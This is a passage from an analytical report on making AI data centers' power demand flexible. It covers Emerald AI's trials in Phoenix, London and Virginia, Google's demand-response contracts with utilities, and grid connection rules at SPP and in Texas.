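Conductor can then cap the GPUs' power, pause jobs, or give a job fewer GPUs. It has two main methods for dividing the slowdown among jobs. The "greedy" method slows the most flexible jobs first and as few others as possible. The "fair" method slows all the flexible jobs in proportion to their limits, so a job with a 50 percent limit slows down twice as much as one with a 25 percent limit.

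*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) compared these methods in Phoenix. The greedy method, which pauses the most flexible jobs first, affected the fewest jobs, while spreading power caps across all jobs kept the average speed highest. A cloud company with many customers might prefer the greedy method because it would have to compensate fewer of them.

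When the cut ends, Conductor raises the power gradually. If every paused job restarted at once, the cluster's demand could jump above its original level while the grid was still recovering. The utilities in Phoenix required demand to stay below that level to avoid this "snap back".

### The Phoenix trial

The trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data center, on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 32 servers. Nvidia, EPRI and the local utility Salt River Project took part. The software company Databricks helped design four mixes of training, fine-tuning and inference jobs, which used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 32 servers ran jobs in each tier.

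| Mix of jobs | No slowdown allowed | Up to 10% | Up to 25% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 50% training, 50% inference | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 50% training, 50% inference, all flexible | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

The second mix was the hardest because 14 servers were exempt. If all servers drew the same amount of power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44 percent to lower the total by 25 percent.

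The team timed two of the tests to coincide with demand peaks on the local grids, using forecasts from the company Amperon. The first was on 1 May, for the utility Arizona Public Service, and the second on 3 May, for Salt River Project. Each time, the cluster took 15 minutes to reduce its power by 25 percent, held it there for three hours, and took another 15 minutes to come back up. The team also reenacted a California grid emergency from August 2020, and during this test the cluster cut its power by 15 percent and then by another 10.

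In all, Colangelo and colleagues report 33 experiments of three to six hours each, with 212 jobs. The cluster met its power target every time, and no job slowed down by more than its tier allowed.

Those limits left Conductor a lot of freedom. In a six-hour experiment, a job in the most flexible tier could stop for an entire three-hour event and still average half its normal speed, which was all its tier required. At least 14 of the 32 servers ran such jobs in every mix. The trial is strong evidence that Conductor can stay within set limits, but much weaker evidence that customers would accept them, because Emerald AI and its partners assigned the tiers themselves, based on what they considered typical for each kind of job. Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and incentives will have to change before customers sign up for slower service.

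The 25 percent reduction covers only the GPUs' power, which the team measured with Nvidia's monitoring tool. If the GPUs used 60 percent of the servers' power and nothing else changed, the servers' total fell by 15 percent. The servers' actual reduction was probably somewhat larger, since pausing a job also reduces the load on the rest of the server.

DCVC, which co-led Emerald AI's latest funding round, writes that the cluster held steady while the local grid "rode out a demand spike". The cluster cannot have helped the grid much. Its GPUs could draw about 102 kW at most, so a 25 percent cut freed up no more than 26 kW. The test also took place on a Saturday, 3 May, well before the worst of the Phoenix summer.

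Colangelo and colleagues link their result to the 100 GW estimate, saying data centers could free up to that much capacity by cutting their power by roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year. But 25 percent is only the average cut in the Duke study, since data centers there give up 0.5 percent of a year's energy over 177 hours, and in the worst hours they cut close to all of their power.

### Surprise requests in London

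The London trial, in December 2025, was more realistic because Emerald AI did not know in advance when the requests would come or which jobs would be running. EPRI and National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent 22 requests over five days, some with no notice. A scheduler picked jobs at random from a list and started a new one whenever there was room.

The cluster, which belonged to the cloud company Nebius, had 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs and drew 130 kW, about as much as 400 British homes. The cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. Since there were only 22 requests, many targets were probably successive steps within the same request. In one test, for example, the cluster had to adjust its power every five minutes to follow the carbon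 emissions of Britain's electricity supply.

One of the surprise requests simulated the British blackout of 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, two power plants dropped 1.38 GW of supply within seconds, and automatic protection cut off about 1.1 million customers. In the test, the cluster reduced its power by 30 percent within 40 seconds. It took about a minute to meet another surprise request, for a 40 percent reduction.

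An industrial battery can respond in less than a second, so Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius are too generous when they compare the 40-second response to a battery's. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, a later account of the same trial, more reasonably compares the response with some reserve and emergency demand response programs. Forty seconds could be fast enough for an overloaded power line, where the operator may have several minutes to act.

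The partners also tested cuts of 10 to 40 percent lasting two to ten hours. During a ten-hour cut of 10 percent, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance. The lower-priority jobs absorbed most of the slowdown.

Emerald AI collected the power data in London, as it had in Phoenix, but this time it could check the GPU readings against Nebius's rack meters. The London results are therefore more reliable, although the rack meters do not measure the power used for the building's cooling.

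The work was fairly easy to slow down. It was mainly fine-tuning existing models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and did not include a chatbot with users waiting for replies. Emerald AI and Nebius chose the jobs and ran the trial while the site was still coming into service. As in Phoenix, no paying customer had to agree to the slowdowns.

Steve Smith of National Grid concluded from the trial that data centers can connect "without major new network capacity", but one 130 kW cluster is limited evidence for that. Britain's rules for non-firm connections also require much more than the trial tested. Emerald AI and its partners explain that the network company may cut up to 100 percent of a non-firm customer's demand during faults, outages or heavy loading, usually without compensation. In a full cut, a site that can shed 40 percent through software would need batteries or generators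 for the rest, or would have to shut down.

### Moving requests from Virginia to Illinois

For work that users are waiting for, Emerald AI tested sending requests elsewhere. It used two Oracle clusters, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs and about 60 kW of demand. During a winter peak in Dominion's territory, the team gradually reduced power use in Ashburn over 15 minutes by capping the GPUs at 375 W and taking some of them out of service. It then held power use at the lower level for three hours.

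As the Ashburn cluster slowed, software that balances requests between the two sites moved about 10 percent of the traffic to Chicago. In Ashburn, replies began around 30 milliseconds later on average, a delay few users would notice. The wait in Chicago also rose briefly, until the cluster brought more GPUs into use.

This worked because Chicago had GPUs to spare. A benchmarking tool generated the requests at a steady rate, although *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* refers to "live inference traffic". Real users would send more requests at some times than at others, and a busy afternoon in Virginia is likely to be busy in Chicago too.

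Power use at the Chicago site rose by 3.1 kW during the test, which offset part of the reduction in Ashburn. Because both cities are in PJM's territory, shifting computing work from Ashburn to Chicago would help more with an overloaded line in Virginia than with a regional shortage of power plants.

Sivaram counts six demonstrations with Nvidia around the world. Detailed results appear to be public for only these three. Another of the six may be a pilot that Nvidia is running with the city's utility at an Nvidia data center in Santa Clara, California. Without published results for the rest, outsiders cannot tell whether those tests were larger or whether any missed a target.

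### From one cluster to a whole site

Conductor met every target in the 55 experiments and requests in Phoenix and London. This is a good record, but it doesn't rule out occasional failures. If Conductor failed 5 percent of the time, it would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing all 55. In the EPRI model with 100 GW of new demand, data centers face an average of 33 events a year, so a site with that failure rate would miss one or two of them each year. The 55 events were also not fully independent, because they came from two clusters and tested many of the same jobs repeatedly.

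A larger site could be easier to control in one respect. When a cluster runs only a few dozen jobs, its power jumps whenever one starts or finishes. With thousands of separate jobs, these changes would mostly cancel out, and Conductor would have more jobs to choose from. A site running one enormous training job would not have this advantage. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 GPUs, so the trial shows little about how a run on tens of thousands would react.

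Cooling makes a larger site harder to control. A utility cares about the power at the site's meter, which includes pumps, fans and chillers as well as computers. The cooling equipment may keep running for a while after the chips slow down, because the heat is still in the building. A cut that takes 40 seconds at the racks could therefore take longer to show up in full at the meter. Emerald AI and its London partners name cooling as a particular difficulty in going from a single cluster to 100 MW, and they describe their 130 kW test as a pilot.

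The tests are also not very independent of Emerald AI, which built the software, helped choose the jobs and collected the power data. Ten of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors work for the company, and the others work for Nvidia, Salt River Project and EPRI. Still, the utilities set the requirements in Phoenix, and National Grid and EPRI chose the requests in London. The journal *Nature Energy* published a version of the Phoenix paper in 2026. In a stronger test, the utility would choose the times without warning, measure the result at its own meter, and publish every event, including the failures.

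Whether Conductor is enough depends on the cuts a utility asks for. A site that must reduce its demand by a quarter for three hours on a few hot afternoons could plausibly do so with the software alone, if it can postpone enough of its work. No published test comes close to the longest and deepest cuts in the EPRI model.

### The Virginia site

The first full-size test is planned for Manassas, Virginia, where the data center company Digital Realty has been building a 96 MW site for Nvidia and Emerald AI. A 25 percent cut there would be 24 MW, roughly a thousand times the cut in Phoenix. The partners announced the site in October 2025 as the Aurora AI Factory. It has since also been called the Vera Rubin AI Research Factory, after a generation of Nvidia chips, and the AI Factory Research Center.

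Its opening date has slipped. S&P Global (2025) reported at the announcement that it would open in the first half of 2026, and an opinion article in Utility Dive said mid-2026. In March 2026, Fortune wrote that it would open later in the year, after a series of successful pilots. In September, Sivaram still expected it "later this year." By early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported that it was running. Unless it has opened without press coverage, it is at least five months behind the original schedule.

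The site could fill several gaps in the earlier tests. It has its own cooling plant and enough GPUs for large training runs. Dominion, PJM and EPRI are helping to run the tests, according to SiliconANGLE, so a utility and a grid operator will see the results directly.

The partners also want the site to serve as a model for others. Emerald AI (2025) describes it as the first to use a new reference design and certification standard for flexible data centers. According to Latitude Media, the goal is to let such sites connect before the utility finishes upgrading its transmission network. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) reports that Nvidia is leading the certification work with Emerald AI, EPRI and PJM. Two companies that sell products for flexible data centers are therefore helping to set the standard for them. PJM's involvement makes the standard more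 credible, but regulators should check that competing software and batteries can qualify on equal terms.

Axios calls the site the first commercial rollout of Emerald AI's software, but some of the site's names suggest that Nvidia will use it at least partly for research. If so, the site will provide little evidence of whether a cloud company's customers would accept slowdowns, because Nvidia can pause its own experiments whenever it likes.

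## Google's agreements to cut data center demand

Google already uses its own software to reduce power demand at full-size data centers. In the launch article, Sivaram cites Google's "nationwide demand-response portfolio of roughly a gigawatt" as proof that AI data centers can support the grid. That gigawatt is the total from contracts with five utilities. Most of the contract terms are secret, and about a third of the total appears to come from a Michigan campus that Google had not built when the alliance launched.

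### From cleaner power to grid emergencies

In 2020 Google began moving some non-urgent computing, such as processing YouTube videos, to times and places where more carbon-free electricity was available. *Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers* (Mehra and Hasegawa, 2023) describes how the company adapted this system for utilities. When a utility warns Google that it expects a shortage, for example because of extreme weather, Google's software sets hourly limits on non-urgent work at the affected data centers. Tasks over the limit run after the event or, in some cases, at a data center on a different grid.

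During Europe's gas shortage in the winter of 2022–23, Google scheduled daily reductions in electricity use from 5 to 9 p.m. at data centers in five countries. It also cut use in Taiwan during peak hours in the summers of 2022 and 2023, and in Oregon, Nebraska and the US Southeast during heat waves and winter storms. Mehra and Hasegawa don't give the size of any of these cuts in megawatts.

Google designed the early system for events that utilities could forecast, not for sudden line failures. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google and the local utility tested demand cuts arranged a day ahead. Latitude Media reports that Google also asked utilities how many events they had in a typical summer, what hours they occurred and how long they lasted, then simulated how much demand it could cut and how often.

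In 2024 Google extended the cuts to machine-learning work, which includes training and running AI models, during three grid events for the Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska. The first contracts to rely on such cuts followed in August 2025, with Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Google announced them in *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* and cautioned that only some locations would be suitable, because services such as Search and Maps, and cloud customers in fields like healthcare, need very reliable computing.

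### The five contracts

By March 2026, Google had also signed contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, bringing the total to 1 GW. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) describes the same method for all the contracts, in which Google limits or shifts part of its machine-learning work.

| Utility | Size of the cut | When Google must cut | What Google receives | Regulators' approval |
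|---|---|---|---|---|
| I&M | Secret | At I&M's request, and in PJM emergencies; limits secret | Bill credits; amount secret | Approved in April 2026 |
| TVA | Not public | Times of grid stress; details not public | Not public | A federal utility, outside state rate regulation |
| Entergy Arkansas | Not public | Not public | A faster connection, according to Google | Not stated by Google |
| Minnesota Power | Not public | Not public | A faster connection, according to Google | Not stated by Google |
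| DTE | 350 MW at a planned 1 GW site | Days of high demand | A faster connection, according to Google | Approved around 1 October 2026; state attorney general seeks a rehearing |

Google will not disclose the exact terms of the agreements, according to *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026). Most of the public detail comes from Indiana and Michigan, where state regulators reviewed the contracts.

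### Fort Wayne, Indiana

The I&M contract covers a data center in Fort Wayne, for which Google announced an initial investment of $2 billion. It provides for two kinds of cuts. I&M can ask for the first kind when it chooses, subject to notice requirements and limits on interruptions. The second kind qualifies under PJM's emergency demand response program. When I&M filed the contract, Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity* reported that Google has to pass compliance tests and pay penalties if it falls short. Google also can't sell its flexibility through any other demand response program.

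In return, Google gets credits on its bill, and I&M recovers their cost from its Indiana customers. Those customers can still save money overall, because I&M has to show PJM every year that it has enough generating capacity to serve them, and a dependable cut in Google's demand reduces the amount it needs.

PJM's auction price for 2026/27 was about $329 per megawatt per day, roughly eleven times the price two years earlier. At that price, a 100 MW cut would be worth about $12 million a year. I&M mostly supplies its own capacity instead of relying on the auction, so its savings could be higher or lower. If it did save $12 million, other customers would gain $4 million if the credits cost $8 million, but lose $3 million if the credits cost $15 million. The public cannot check whether other customers would gain or lose, because the size of the cut and the formula for the credits are both secret.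 I&M acknowledged that it had not calculated the savings from the cuts it can call at its own discretion.

Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, had access to the full contract. According to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026), Mellinger said that the required cut was only a small percentage of the site's demand, so I&M's peak would still rise substantially even if Google did everything it had promised. Mellinger also thought the penalties might cover only part of the cost if Google failed to cut during a peak. But Mellinger found the terms stricter than those of I&M's existing programs and supported the contract, provided that I&M disclosed more of it and reconsidered the penalties.

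The commission approved the contract on 29 April 2026 and found the penalties adequate. I&M had argued that the terms should stay confidential because publishing them would harm Google, weaken I&M in future negotiations and help competing utilities. The commission found that I&M had not given enough evidence for this, and it opened a separate proceeding to decide what should become public. The terms remain sealed until that proceeding ends.

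Google supported the secrecy with an affidavit from its vice president of engineering. The secrecy fits poorly with the alliance's call for standard performance metrics and shared operating data. A company can share data with a grid operator without publishing its prices, but Mellinger wanted other utilities to use the contract as a model, and they can't do that without seeing its terms. The commission also declined to require similar commitments from other new large customers, because the case concerned only one customer.

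### Van Buren Township, Michigan

Google's contract with DTE is the only one whose size is public. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Latitude Media that a proposed 1 GW campus outside Detroit would include 350 MW of demand response. That is 35 percent of the site's planned demand, slightly more than the 31 percent OpenAI has promised in Georgia. It also appears to be a much larger share than in Fort Wayne. This suggests that Google either expects to run different work at the two sites or is willing to accept more interruption where it needs more from the utility.

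DTE's demand peaked at 10.1 GW in 2022, according to Planet Detroit (2026). The campus could add nearly 10 percent to that peak, or about 6.4 percent if Google delivered the full cut during the peak. DTE also plans 450 MW of batteries and 1.6 GW of renewable power to serve the site. If the batteries were full and Google made the full cut, together they could offset 800 MW of the campus's demand for a few hours, with more than half coming from the batteries.

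The Michigan Public Service Commission approved DTE's contracts for the Google data center about two weeks after the alliance's launch (Allnutt, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, 2026). The campus won final local approval later in October (Allnutt, *Google data center wins final approval in Wayne County*, 2026).

In June, Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel filed testimony arguing that the 20-year contracts did not adequately protect other customers from the site's costs, according to her department's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026). At the end of October, she challenged the commission's decision by asking it to rehear the case, as the department announced in *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026).

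### What "1 gigawatt" counts

The gigawatt is the sum of the maximum cuts Google has agreed to across its contracts. Terrell calls it demand response "capacity", and Tyler Norris, the lead author of the Duke study and now at Google, described it to Harder as power demand that the company can reduce when needed. It does not measure energy saved, and Google could report the same gigawatt even if no utility ever asked for a cut. If the five utilities asked for the full amount for 100 hours in a year, Google would use 100 gigawatt-hours less during those hours, but it would use some of that energy later to catch up on postponed work.

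Google could not have cut its demand by a gigawatt when Sivaram wrote in September that it "runs" this portfolio. The 350 MW in Michigan is for a new data center, so if the total includes it, as Terrell's announcement implies, no more than about 650 MW could have been available. The real amount was probably lower, because Terrell says the Arkansas and Minnesota contracts are also for new data centers.

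No single grid could use the whole gigawatt either. I&M is in PJM, TVA runs its own system, and the other three utilities are in MISO. A cut in Tennessee would relieve a shortage in Michigan only if the lines between them had spare capacity.

Google's data centers used 42 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), or an average of 4.8 GW. The gigawatt in Google's five contracts equals 21 percent of that average, but the two figures cover different sites, so the percentage is not the share of its computing that Google can switch off. The 4.8 GW includes data centers outside the United States, which the contracts do not cover, and the gigawatt includes at least one site that was not yet using any power.

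Google's data center demand grew 38.4 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* gives a similar figure, 37 percent, for the company's electricity demand. The growth added about 11.7 TWh of data center demand worldwide that year, or 1.3 GW on average, which is more than all five contracts could remove at once.

### Cuts on record

The clearest public example from 2025 or 2026 involves a utility outside the five contracts. Wittenberg reports that Google reduced demand at an Oklahoma data center during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, at the request of the Grand River Dam Authority, a public power agency. She does not say by how much or for how long.

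Google does not appear to have publicly reported any demand cuts under the five contracts. The I&M contract took effect only when regulators approved it, so by December 2026 it had been in effect for just one summer. I&M has agreed to tell the Indiana commission how often and for how many hours it interrupts Google, but wants to do so confidentially, so other utilities might not learn how well Google performed.

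Google has cut power use at working data centers at the request of utilities, over several years and in several countries, but it has published few numbers. Emerald AI's record, by contrast, consists of detailed measurements from small test clusters. Google's experience is good evidence that a large company can build demand response into its normal operations, but weak evidence about how large a cut utilities can count on. Measurements from a trial with Duke Energy at Google's site in Lenoir, North Carolina, part of a research program led by EPRI, could help show this.

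### Whether any site connected sooner

Google says its contracts speed up connections. Terrell writes that the Arkansas, Minnesota and Michigan contracts use demand response to help new data centers "connect more rapidly". Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) make the same claim about large customers in general in the Google paper *AI’s Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*. Neither source includes an example of a site that opened early or a figure for the time saved.

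Wittenberg writes that Google is using its flexibility to move to the front of the grid connection queue. In the same article, Tom Wilson of EPRI says that large technology companies are interested in flexibility because it can get them connected "months to years faster". This explains why they sign such agreements, but it doesn't show that any data center was connected faster as a result.

Google's agreement to cut demand at Fort Wayne did not speed up the site's first connection, because I&M switched on the supply in November 2024, eight months before it filed the contract and 17 months before the contract took effect. The contract may help Google expand there, since it reduces the generating capacity that I&M needs. But the reward described in the commission's order is a bill credit, so this part of the deal is ordinary demand response. At PJM's latest price, even a 100 MW cut would earn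 Google only about 0.6 percent of its initial investment each year, so Google may well have hoped for more than the credit.

The Michigan campus could become an example, but only after it connects. Even then, the batteries and renewable power might contribute as much to an early opening as Google's promise to cut demand. DTE could settle the question by estimating publicly when it could have served the campus without the 350 MW cut and listing the upgrades that the cut made unnecessary.

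Individual contracts also take time to approve. Indiana's commission took nine months to decide on I&M's contract. DTE had asked for a decision by 10 September, according to Planet Detroit, and waited about three weeks longer. Such delays matter little if flexibility saves a developer four years, but they could use up most of the benefit if it saves only one. A utility could avoid much of the delay by getting its regulator to approve standard terms once and offering them to every data center that qualifies.

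## Places that already offer flexible customers an earlier connection

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in parts of the central United States, already has standard terms for large customers that want power early. One service offers a quick connection study to customers that bring new generation, and another connects customers before the network is ready if they accept power cuts. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, has adopted a similar offer but cannot yet operate it. Texas also requires new large customers to accept cuts in an emergency, whether or not they get anything in return.

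### A 90-day study for customers that bring generation

FERC (2026) accepted SPP's study process for "high impact large loads", effective 15 January. The compliance company Certrec defines these in *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service* as customers of at least 50 MW connected at more than 69 kilovolts, or at least 10 MW at lower voltages.

According to SPP, the 90-day study is for large customers paired with new or planned generation, so a data center that offers only to slow down its computing would not qualify on that basis. The 90 days also cover only the study. If engineers find that a line would overload, someone still has to build a new one or find a way to manage without it.

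The paired power plant also gets a faster but limited connection. According to Orrick, SPP caps the plant's output at the demand it forecasts for the data center each hour. If the forecast for 3 a.m. is 220 MW, a 300 MW plant may produce only 220 MW, which avoids upgrades to carry the other 80 MW elsewhere. The cap could also waste some of the data center's flexibility. If the data center cut its use during a regional shortage, the plant might not be allowed to send the spare power to anyone else unless SPP made an exception. Certrec adds that the plant's agreement ends automatically after five years.

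Every high impact large load, flexible or not, has some obligations. Climate Solutions Law, a legal blog, lists hourly demand forecasts, ride-through requirements, equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect the site remotely, and a limit of 20 MW per minute on how fast demand may rise or fall.

The last of these could restrict how quickly a flexible data center cuts its power. In London, Emerald AI's test cluster cut its power by 30 percent in 40 seconds. A 100 MW site that did the same would change its demand by 45 MW per minute, more than twice SPP's limit. If the limit also applies to cuts that SPP orders, the site would need 90 seconds, which is still quick enough for most purposes. A 500 MW site would need seven and a half minutes for the same percentage cut.

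### Seven years of non-firm service

SPP's other offer, the Conditional High Impact Large Load Service (CHILLS), is much closer to what the alliance wants. FERC approved it on 5 June 2026, and SPP had asked to start it on 1 July. A data center may use whatever transmission capacity others have not reserved, for up to seven years, while it waits for upgrades or for its own power plant. In exchange, SPP may cut the data center's supply in a grid emergency or when other unforeseen conditions require it.

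According to Certrec, CHILLS service has the same priority as monthly non-firm service when power is cut, and is cut before any kind of firm service. Suppose a line can bring 1,000 MW into an area and firm customers normally use 900 MW, which leaves 100 MW for a new data center. If firm customers use 960 MW on a very hot day, the data center must reduce its use to 40 MW so that they still get all the power they need.

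SPP does not guarantee a maximum number of hours without power, which makes it difficult for a developer to decide how many batteries to buy. The risk can also grow during the seven years if another firm customer connects to the same line or a second data center signs up for CHILLS, since either would leave less spare capacity. A developer could estimate the cuts from a detailed study of the local network, but the estimate would depend on a guess about who else will connect.

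The seven-year limit stops customers from staying on SPP's cheap temporary service indefinitely. It also puts some of the risk of late construction on the data center. If a line took nine years to build, the customer would have neither service for two years. A developer who can't get a firm date for the line has reason to hesitate to spend billions of dollars on the building.

Since August 2025, SPP has also been able to study a request before the customer has secured enough generation to meet its ten-year demand forecast. Many applications used to stall at this point. CHILLS would do little for such a customer if SPP could not begin the study.

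### The compulsory cut-off in Texas

Texas took a different approach with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that generally covers new or expanded sites above 75 MW. Utilities that serve certain new customers on the high-voltage network must have equipment and procedures to cut off those customers' power during, or just before, firm load shed. In firm load shed, the grid operator orders blackouts for ordinary customers because supply cannot meet demand. GridLab's *The Texas Flex* (2026) calls this "kill switch" requirement the most contentious part of the law.

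Data centers must accept the cut-off and get no faster connection in return. It should help protect households during a disaster such as a severe winter storm, but it does little to shorten the queue, because a local line can be overloaded even when the state has plenty of power. To avoid building more local lines, planners need customers who will cut their demand much earlier and more often.

The law also requires ERCOT to create a voluntary service that pays large customers to reduce demand, with the customers competing on price. A data center is unlikely to be paid much for offering to shut down only in emergencies when the law would require it to shut down anyway.

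Regulators apparently had a similar concern when they approved an AI data center beside a Texas wind farm in July 2026. According to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026), their order requires the data center to cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies and limits its participation in demand response programs. The order could become an early template for other sites that take power directly from a neighboring plant.

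### How Texas plans to reward controllable demand

In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved Batch Zero, a process in which ERCOT studies many large customers together. Utilities used to study them one at a time, and each new project could invalidate another's study. Under Batch Zero, ERCOT works out how much power the network can reliably deliver to each site in each of the next six years.

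In *ERCOT approves implementing new Batch Zero process for large load interconnections* (2026), the law firm Willkie expects many large customers to be guaranteed significantly less power than their full capacity. These customers can either accept the guaranteed amount until the upgrades are complete, or register as a "provisional controllable load resource" (PCLR) and use more whenever the local lines have room.

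Suppose a data center needs 300 MW but ERCOT can guarantee only 120 MW in its first year. As an ordinary customer, it cannot exceed 120 MW that year. As a PCLR, it receives a new limit every five minutes from the same program that sets power plants' output. The limit might be 300 MW at night, 220 MW in the afternoon and 120 MW after a nearby line fails.

The main terms appear in ERCOT's *Provisional Controllable Load Resource for Batch Zero Interconnection Study Form* (2026):

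- ERCOT does not promise that the site will ever receive more than its guaranteed amount.
- The customer has to follow each limit, and repeated failures may cost it its PCLR status. It would then have to stay at the guaranteed amount until new studies are complete.
- The customer can leave the arrangement early with 120 days' notice, and again falls back to the guaranteed amount.
- ERCOT sets an end date for the obligation, after which the site can become an ordinary firm customer.
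- A company that buys the site takes on the same obligations.

Losing PCLR status would be a severe penalty. In the example, the owner would have to leave up to 180 MW of equipment idle, which would probably cost far more than a normal fine. ERCOT keeps some discretion over when to impose this penalty, along with its other penalties. Planners can also rely on the guaranteed amount as the highest demand they must always be able to serve.

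The example also shows how deep the cuts might be. Going from 300 to 120 MW is a 60 percent reduction, but the largest cut that Emerald AI's software made in London was 40 percent. The site would have to get the remaining 60 MW from batteries or generators, or shut down more of its computers. A data center guaranteed 240 MW would never have to cut by more than 20 percent, so the software alone might be enough.

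The developer first asks ERCOT to study the site as a PCLR, and decides after seeing these numbers. It can accept both the guaranteed and the maximum amount, reduce either, or take only the guaranteed power. This is sensible for both sides, because a developer who knows what restrictions to expect is less likely to promise something it cannot deliver. It would be better still if ERCOT could estimate how many hours each restriction will apply.

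In comments from March 2026, Emerald AI recommended including controllable loads in Batch Zero, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), which records how these rules developed. ERCOT introduced the PCLR four weeks later. Other companies had made related requests, so the change cannot be credited to Emerald AI alone.

#### Customers with their own power plants

Another optional path in Batch Zero is for sites that build their own power plants. ERCOT limits how much the whole site may draw from the grid, and those plants supply the rest. GridLab describes an earlier version in which the site had to stay within its limit even after its largest internal failure.

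A 400 MW data center with a grid limit of 150 MW could meet that condition with six 50 MW engines. If one failed, the other five would supply 250 MW and the grid 150 MW. Two 150 MW turbines would have the same total output, but losing one would leave the site 100 MW short, so it would need a battery, a spare generator or a way to reduce computing very quickly.

#### Borrowing a rule from power plants

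Texas has long let power plants connect before the network could always carry their full output. When the lines are full, ERCOT cuts some plants back, and their owners lose the sale. The PCLR applies this "connect and manage" approach to customers.

GridLab points out that the economics differ for power plants and customers. A power plant typically loses tens of dollars for each megawatt-hour it cannot sell, while a customer loses whatever it would have produced with the electricity. One study found that some Texas customers put that loss at about $667,000 per megawatt-hour, over 130 times ERCOT's price cap of $5,000. GridLab adds that AI companies may value an earlier start even more highly. If so, they would accept the cuts but try to make them as rare as possible, so they have a good reason to choose sites carefully.

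The approach suits Texas's current shortage, which seems to be more of power lines than of power plants. GridLab cites an assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation that put the state's reserve of generating capacity at 67.9 percent for summer 2026, compared with a target of 13.75 percent. Power plants could become the tighter constraint if even a modest part of the queue gets built.

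### Where Texas stands in December 2026

On the day the commission approved Batch Zero, ERCOT (2026) published a timetable for it. Developers would apply by 10 July, receive their study results in spring 2027 and commit money in the second quarter. ERCOT would publish the final transmission plan that fall. Applications for the next batch would open in summer 2027.

Batch Zero and the path for customers with their own generation took effect on 11 July 2026, but the part for flexible customers will take longer. ERCOT must first build the systems that will control PCLRs, which it expects to take 8 to 12 months. ERCOT's *Partial Implementation Details of PGRR145/NPRR1325, Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) shows that it postponed some rules, including those on dispatch and on how fast these customers must change their demand. A data center could therefore apply in July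 to become a PCLR but could not yet operate as one.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data center connections until the state had checked the projects' ownership and use of energy, water and public money. By then the queue had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served. The commission let ERCOT miss its deadline for sorting the applicants, and on 3 September ERCOT issued conditional decisions on which projects could enter Batch Zero, according to *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026).

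Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to deliver the results of its audit by 10 December and would miss the April 2027 date for the Batch Zero study. ERCOT had not yet set a new date for the study, and an analyst at the bank Jefferies thought the 2027 legislative session might cause more delay. The audit also held up 17 large projects, most of them data centers, that needed only permission to switch on. Together they would eventually draw about 6.6 GW.

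The halt therefore probably still applied in early December. Even if the audit ends on time, a PCLR is unlikely to use more than its guaranteed amount before mid-2027, because neither the study nor the control systems will be ready. Flexibility also cannot shorten delays unrelated to the grid's capacity, such as the months lost to the audit, when even a data center that promised to shut down every afternoon would have had to explain its water use to the governor.

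### The pilot in Santa Clara

Silicon Valley Power, the utility owned by the city of Santa Clara, California, announced a flexible-load program with Emerald AI on 21 April 2026. The alliance calls it the first in the nation. The city's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026) describes it as a pilot to demonstrate how flexible data centers can free up grid capacity.

According to the American Public Power Association, Emerald AI works with some of Silicon Valley Power's major customers, and the utility uses the company's software to request temporary cuts in electricity use when the grid needs them. The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand — and Soon Will Also Manage It* places the pilot at an Nvidia data center and describes the utility as "among the first" to manage data center power in real time, a more cautious claim than the alliance's.

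Santa Clara is an unusually good place to try this. The director of its utility told California legislators in *AI Energy Impacts* (Procos, 2026) that the utility serves 58 data centers and has a peak demand of 746 MW. Data centers use 60 percent of its electricity. If they also accounted for 60 percent of peak demand, they would draw about 450 MW at peak, and a 25 percent cut by all of them would free up more than 110 MW. The city covers 19 square miles, so almost any such reduction is close to the lines that need relief.

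The 58 sites would average less than 8 MW each, which is too small for SPP's services or Batch Zero. A successful pilot could show how to combine the flexibility of many ordinary data centers, which the large-customer programs don't do. But Silicon Valley Power does not appear to have published rules for who qualifies, how many hours they must reduce their power use, what they pay if they don't, or how much sooner they can expand. Until it does, the pilot is a test of technology with existing customers, and developers planning new sites have no program to join.

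### Services tied to a power plant, and contracts with one customer

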